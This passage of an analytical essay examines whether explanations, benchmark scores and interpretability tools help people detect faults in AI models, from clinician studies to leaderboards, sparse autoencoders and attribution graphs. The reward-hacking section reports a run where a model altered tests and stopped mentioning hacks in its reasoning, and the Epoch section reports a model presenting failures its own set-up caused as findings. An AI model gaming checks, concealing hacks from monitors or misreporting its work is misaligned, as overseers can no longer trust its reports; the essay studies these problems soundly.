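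The researchers had made the fault easy to see. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations could show, for example, that the model was using low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model. However, the study was a web survey with younger-than-average participants, so clinicians on a ward might behave differently.

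### Why better accuracy can mean fewer errors caught

Later research has mostly measured how well people perform overall, which is a different question from whether they notice faults. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice that is right with probability a, and people follow right advice with probability r and wrong advice with probability w. Their accuracy is

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

If the model is right 80 percent of the time and people follow 80 percent of its advice, whether right or wrong, they are 68 percent accurate. If an explanation only makes them more trusting, and they follow 90 percent of all advice, their accuracy rises to 74 percent even though they catch 10 percent of the model's errors instead of 20.

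Even the overall gains from explanations are small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on classification tasks, with 7,706 participants. People who saw AI advice with explanations did better than people who saw the advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations, which would be 0.9 percentage points if scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. It did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases.

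A test of 35 neurosurgeons shows the same pattern. They read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with heatmaps added. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the predictions, but only to 88.5 percent with the heatmaps, and that this second increase was not statistically significant.

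Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that experiments give people too little chance to learn. They re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the studies had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. People who worked with AI and had explanations but no such feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Those who had both did 0.30 better, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

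This is a reasonable hypothesis, but none of the 74 studies experimentally varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. As far as the design shows, Jabbour's clinicians got no feedback in the version The Hospitalist describes. Many doctors get none in practice either, and may not learn for weeks whether a diagnosis was right. Feedback can also mislead people. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians gave more doses of a drug to simulated patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, and then judged the drug more effective for those patients.

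### Trust, expectations and time

One proposed reason people miss faults is that any explanation makes a model look more competent. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the US bar exam and that everyone else will pass. The model is less accurate (93.7 percent) than predicting that everyone will pass (94.8 percent), but its accuracy sounds impressive to someone who doesn't know that baseline.

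The researchers divided 83 members of the public into three groups, and each person judged whether eight candidates would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had built the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The information was true but didn't show which features the model used.

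People with the fullest display agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent in the other groups, and accepted more of its errors. They also reported more trust in it than the group with the least information. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. No one in any group worked out the rule. The experiment shows that irrelevant detail can reassure people, but it does not test an accurate attribution, which would have ranked race and gender highest.

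Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, did use real SHAP values. They asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from a model with planted errors. About half of the participants saw explanations, and they found the model somewhat more transparent. Among people who thought the model equally competent and equally responsible for the decision, those who found it more transparent abandoned fewer correct answers for wrong advice. But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible, and both attitudes went with following more wrong advice. Overall, finding the model more transparent went with more of these mistakes. Only the explanations were assigned at random, so the links between attitudes and mistakes are correlations.

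The form of an explanation can affect trust too. Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, found that physicians placed more simple trust in advice that pointed to an area of the X-ray than in advice backed by similar past images, whether or not the advice was correct. The 220 physicians included 132 radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* (The study calls the past images a "global" explanation, although they accompany a single case.)

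People can over-trust a model even when it gives no explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. An explanation therefore has to overcome a strong tendency to follow advice, and it does harm if it strengthens that tendency.

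Explanations that match what people expect can also mislead them. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that correct explanations mislead people into accepting wrong advice. For example, an accurate description of a shadow on an X-ray might persuade a doctor to accept a mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia. Checking that the description is true would not reveal the error, which is in the inference from the shadow to the diagnosis.

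People may also barely read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, which came with an explanation in most groups, and then chose again. They spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45 percent of cases. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those who saw it did not comply.

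The researchers later decided they had hidden the instruction too well. The instruction also appeared in a case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and agreement cut the time people spent by almost half. Spending less time when the AI agrees is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes people least likely to check for errors they share with the model.

Spending more time on a suggestion might not help. People's final answers were right 75 percent of the time when they spent less than two seconds on the suggestion, and 67 percent of the time when they spent more than 20. This suggests that slow readers found little that quick readers had missed. Harder cases probably took longer, so the drop doesn't show that reading explanations makes people less accurate.

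### When explanations help users

Some experiments are more encouraging. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found that domain experts performed better on visual inspection tasks when they were given heatmaps. Heatmaps suit inspection because an expert can look at the highlighted spot and see whether it contains a defect. Clinicians who see a highlighted bone, by contrast, have to work out what it implies about a lung diagnosis.

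Written reasons may help in a similar way. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 physicians diagnosed radiology cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from a language model. Those given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percent more accurate than those given no advice and 7.2 percent more accurate than those given the model's standard output. Each group had at most 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A physician can check the model's reasoning about the patient against medical knowledge, even if it does not describe how the model reached its answer.

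Some positive results don't show whether explanations help people notice faults. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians more trusting would have raised their scores. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study with a better design, which mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Yet the review also lists this study among those that found over-reliance or a related bias. Both findings can be true because a combined score can rise while people catch fewer errors.

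Making people think before they accept an AI's advice may work better than adding an explanation. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that did this, such as requiring a first answer before showing the AI's, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though participants liked them less. Users may also benefit from knowing where a model tends to fail. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment in which explaining an AI system's weaknesses improved joint performance on a control task. A breakdown of errors by group could help radiologists, for instance, learn that a model misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain.

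### Developers looking for an unknown fault

Developers have more time and more data than users, but they may not know what they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on an irrelevant signal. In one dataset, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and in others they used stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85 percent of them to the class associated with that signal.

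They then asked 200 people to assess models that classified dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions:

- SmoothGrad heatmaps, which highlight influential pixels;
- concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the analyst names, such as stripes;
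- the training images that most influenced the prediction.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
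| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure, but a developer with doubts might investigate further. The ratings are coarse, and people who had a warning but saw only predictions rated the faulty model above the sound one.

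The researchers' analysis of the explanations helps explain the result. Heatmaps could reveal a visible tag only if the X-ray contained one. Concept scores require someone to think of the concept first. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on a blurred background. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not use it, so a developer who sees a highlighted tag still has to remove it and run the model again. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some methods' ability to reveal unknown signals, but it tests the methods rather than the people who use them.

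Many developers summarise a model by averaging SHAP values. For *Summarize with Caution*, a Microsoft study, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed seven people with experience of tools that do this. Each first saw features ranked by average absolute SHAP value, then three more rankings computed from the same SHAP values. The three were based on the full range of each feature's SHAP values, the range without the extremes, and how often the feature was among the top three for a case.

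The rankings could differ a lot. In a model of income, capital gains ranked third by average importance but were among the top three features for only 20 percent of people. Five of the seven participants looked for such disagreements to learn about the model or start debugging it. One traced the ranking of capital gains to a few extreme values. Another, working with health records, found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is probably a data error.

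Seeing more of the model's complexity also made participants less certain that they understood it. The researchers had hoped for this, because the usual ranking had made people overconfident. But participants worried about how long the comparison would take, and one said that it would be easy to skip in industry. The study had no control group and no planted fault, so while it shows how developers might use several rankings, it doesn't measure how many more faults they would find.

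Examining a model's errors individually or in groups has also revealed unsuspected faults, as with the chest drains and the pacemakers. Those cases don't show how often this works, or whether developers find more faults with an error report than without one.

### The person who wants to contest a decision

None of these experiments tested people contesting a decision about themselves. Correll's participants were members of the public, but they judged strangers for pay. An applicant has more reason to read carefully and knows her own record, so the experiments' results may not apply to her.

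The choice of explanation could make a large difference to a Black man who Correll's model predicts will fail. He could study every chart in the fullest display and conclude that his grades were to blame. A counterfactual could instead show him that the model would have predicted a pass if his record had said "female".

An experiment on whether explanations help people contest decisions would have to include both wrongful and justified refusals, and measure whether people challenge the wrongful ones. Asking whether they liked the explanation would not be enough, because Correll and colleagues found that the fullest display satisfied people most but also led them to agree most often with a discriminatory model.

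## Do the same limits apply to large language models?

The models discussed so far mostly take a fixed list of features and return a score. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes any text and generates more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The limits of metrics and explanations also apply to these models, and most of those limits are more severe.

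A test set of loan applications contains one kind of case, with one recorded outcome for each. People ask a language model to repair a program, summarise a contract or plan a wedding. Such tasks have many good answers, so someone has to judge the results, and an overall score averages over tasks as well as cases. Explanation is also harder, because free text has no income column that an analyst could raise while holding the other columns fixed, and a 500-token answer comes from 500 separate predictions, each of which could have its own explanation.

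### Whose tasks go into the average?

A lender's overall accuracy weights each group by its share of the applicants. Tasks have no natural shares, so whoever builds a benchmark index, a single score that combines many tests, has to choose which tests to include and how much each one counts.

The research group Epoch AI publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering tests alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Astra's overall lead came partly from mathematics, where it scored 170. A company choosing a programming assistant by the index would therefore have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

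Another benchmark, GDPx, shows how much the choice of tasks depends on judgement. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that its 206 tasks come from fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and finance. They deliberately left out government and real estate, and they criticise rival benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, although they call it bad at software engineering, which is one of the 11 fields. A city council could learn little from the ranking or that criticism about how well the model would help with planning applications.

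An average can also mix levels of difficulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its games of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at the basic difficulty and 17 percent at the hardest. The average of the two, 57.5 percent, is far from both.

### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch scored the results against the requirements it sets for its employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of these requirements on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch*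 (2026).

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared the models' successors on Epoch's tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the index. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees.

With so few tasks, the size of the gap is uncertain. If 11 tasks count equally and a model's score on one rises from 40 to 90 percent by luck, its average rises by about 4.5 points. A gap of 17 points would take several such changes in the same direction. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, so a law firm or a hospital might find a smaller gap, or one in the opposite direction.

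A score of 65 percent does not mean that a model completed 65 percent of the tasks. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the models' work if a person had submitted it. They also suspect that the models met mainly the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them.

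The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter rule, counting the share of real freelance projects on which human judges rate an AI agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 15.8 percent, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index was launched. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's because the projects and models differ, but the scoring rule alone can make a large difference. If each project has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each one, it will meet 95 percent of the requirements on average, but all 20 in only 36 percent of projects.

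### Leaderboards that users can slice

If the weights in an average are a matter of choice, users could choose their own. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for doing this, built from votes on LMArena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The site's leaderboard combines these votes into a single ranking.

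The researchers analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They had a language model describe the topic of each prompt, then grouped the descriptions into 400 clusters and the clusters into 53 categories. About 30 percent of the prompts concerned software or AI. More than 1,000 were just greetings such as "hi there", and voters chose a winner in 79 percent of those, although the answers often hardly differed. In another 205, users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

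The models' rankings changed with the topic. The ranking for home maintenance correlated with the overall ranking at more than 0.93, but the ranking for data processing and analysis correlated at only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the top 20 overall, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. With 53 models and 53 categories, some of the 2,809 combinations will look unusual by chance, but MiniMax-M1's result in mathematics was more than eight standard errors from its results elsewhere, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

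In the tool, users pick the categories that matter to them, set a weight for each and see the ranking change. They can also read the prompts behind a result, which helps because a category's name may not describe its contents well. Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI models tried the tool. Jung and colleagues think it helped the participants read rankings more critically, but did not test whether they then chose better models.

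The tool faces the same trade-off between detail and precision as any breakdown by group. Each model took part in an average of about 5,100 comparisons, or about 97 per category but only 13 per cluster. If a model wins 9 of 13 comparisons, the 95 percent interval for its true win rate runs from 42 to 87 percent. The tool also groups prompts by topic rather than purpose. A student who wants to understand an algebra problem and an engineer who wants a quick check may type the same prompt even though they need different answers.

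Slicing also does not change what the votes measure. For 2,143 mathematical problems with a definite answer, the researchers had two other language models mark both responses and kept only the cases in which the markers agreed. When exactly one response was right, voters chose it 74 percent of the time. When both were right, voters still picked a winner in 56 percent of cases, perhaps because they preferred one style of explanation. The votes are a proxy for correctness, even in a ranking that gives mathematics a weight of 100 percent.

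The narrowest possible slice is a single prompt. Jung and colleagues mention a framework called Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which produces a separate ranking for each one. It trains a language model on past votes to read a prompt and return a strength b for every model on the list. The predicted probability that a voter will prefer model i to model j is then

1 / (1 + e^(b_j − b_i))

If one model's strength is 1 higher than another's, the framework predicts that it will win 73 percent of the time. Such predictions can help a company send each request to the model most likely to handle it well. But the prediction for a new prompt relies on votes about similar ones, so it is least reliable for unusual requests. It also covers only how well a model will do, not what the model's answer depends on.

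### A penalty that changed the wording

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks like a local explanation of each output, available without extra work, and developers can search it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. For instance, a model might alter a test so that faulty code passes.

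In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a small training run, separate from any model the company offers, in which a penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the model's reasoning | down 61% |
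| Signs of reward hacking in its solutions | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that it did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent as the signs of hacking, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, the count of terms greatly exaggerated even the fall in openly discussed hacks.

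Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, though we cannot tell from two small runs how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

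Models now also often write that they suspect they are being tested, so their test scores may not describe how they behave in use.

### Sparse autoencoders: a global description

Since a model's wording can mislead, some researchers study the calculations inside it. At each layer of a language model, every token has a list of numbers called an activation vector, which later layers use to predict the next token. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that breaks the whole vector into parts that may be easier to understand:

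1. Run the language model on a large collection of texts and record the activation vectors at one layer.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from a long list of fixed directions, using only a few of them for any one token.
3. Treat each direction as an internal feature. The amount of it in a vector is the feature's activation.
4. For each feature, collect the texts in which its activation is highest, and have a person or another language model write a label that describes what they share.

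If h is the activation vector, d_i the direction of feature i and a_i its activation, then

h = b + Σ a_i d_i + e

where b is a constant and e is the error, the part of the vector that the features fail to rebuild. A common form of training minimises the squared length of e plus λ Σ a_i, and a larger λ produces fewer active features but a larger error.

The result is a global explanation, because a label such as "complaints about prices" is supposed to describe the feature in every text. It has gaps like those of earlier global methods. The error term has no label, but it can carry information that affects the output. If an analyst replaces h with the rebuilt vector, which differs slightly from h, the language model's predictions can change even if the analyst alters no features.

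Labels are often less reliable than they look. Suppose a feature is active in 10,000 places and the labeller reads only the 20 strongest activations, all of them in complaints about prices. The other 99.8 percent may include praise for low prices or plain lists of figures. To test a label, researchers can give it to someone who has not seen the examples and ask them to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. Even a label that passes this test describes only when the feature is active, not what it does to the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* makes this criticism of most current labelling. Finding out what a feature does requires changing it and running the model.

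### Attribution graphs: a local description

An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at one particular token. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in 2025, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a prompt and the token that the model produced next.
2. Build a stand-in for the model in which sparse features, similar to those of an autoencoder, do the work of some of its layers.
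3. Add error terms so that the stand-in reproduces the model's numbers exactly on this prompt.
4. Hold fixed the model's attention, which determines how much information passes from each earlier token to each later one. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product, the first feature's activation times a fixed weight.
5. Draw an arrow for each effect, and remove features and arrows that contribute little to the chosen token.
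6. Check the graph by changing some of the features in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, the researchers gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its output was "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" led to features related to Texas, and these, together with features related to capitals, led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This result is much better evidence than the graph alone, because the replacement might have had no effect.

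By contrast, the stand-in's exact match with the model on the chosen prompt proves little, because the error terms make up any remaining difference. Error terms also appear in the graph as unexplained sources of input. If a feature receives 3 units of input from the Texas features, 1 from the features for capitals and 2 from error terms, a third of its input is unexplained. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also does not show why the model attended to "Dallas" rather than another word.

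A graph also covers only one prompt. The model might use different steps to answer the same question in French, or a question about a less famous city. Averaging the arrows over many prompts could cancel out opposite effects, as averaging SHAP values did in the product model.

### Testing SHAP on internal features

The SHAP test on a language model's internal features, in which averaging lost information about direction, dates from October 2026. It used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by today's standards, with an autoencoder of 32,768 features at one layer. The texts were single sentences from film reviews. The researchers trained two simple classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to judge from the internal features whether a review was positive. The classifiers were right about 76 and 74 percent of the time, respectively. The researchers then applied SHAP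 to each one.

To measure a feature's real effect, the researchers set its activation to zero and recorded how the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. They compared the result with a run in which they rebuilt the vector without altering any feature, so the autoencoder's error would not count as an effect. For each of 100 sentences, they checked how well that sentence's SHAP values predicted the effects, and how well the averages over many sentences did. The table shows the mean rank correlations.

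| What the scores predict | Features compared | Linear: own values | Linear: averages | Network: own values | Network: averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | All candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Size of the effect | Active ones only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction of the effect | All candidates | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Direction of the effect | Active ones only | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

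The gap in the first row is large because many features with high averages are inactive in any given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature has no effect. Among active features, the averages even did significantly better for the neural network.

The SHAP values for a single sentence predicted direction only weakly, with correlations of at most 0.14, but the averaged values tended to give the wrong direction. This may be partly because, for a linear classifier, a feature's averaged SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the sentences explained and in the baseline sentences. If the two samples are similar, that difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly due to chance.

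Another result from the paper fits this explanation. When the researchers increased features instead of switching them off, the linear classifier's plain weights predicted the direction of the effect with a correlation of 0.41, compared with −0.05 for averaged SHAP values. The weights are also a global description, so the loss of direction seems to come from averaging SHAP values, and a different global summary can avoid it.

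SHAP explained the classifiers, whereas the interventions changed the language model. A feature can help a classifier judge reviews even if GPT-2 makes little use of it when predicting the next word, so a low correlation does not prove that SHAP described the classifier wrongly. But it does show that an analyst should not treat an explanation of the classifier as an explanation of the language model. Doing so would be the same mistake as trusting a surrogate without checking its fidelity.

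A developer could not have relied on agreement between methods to confirm an explanation either. For the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, yet all three predicted measured effects poorly.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. They added a clause expressing an opinion to some neutral sentences, and deleted the only word expressing an opinion from other sentences. They then tested whether attributions could identify the features whose activation the edit had changed. The AUC was 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, barely better than guessing. Attributions may therefore be of little use to a developer who wants to know why a model left something out, such as a warning about a dangerous drug interaction.
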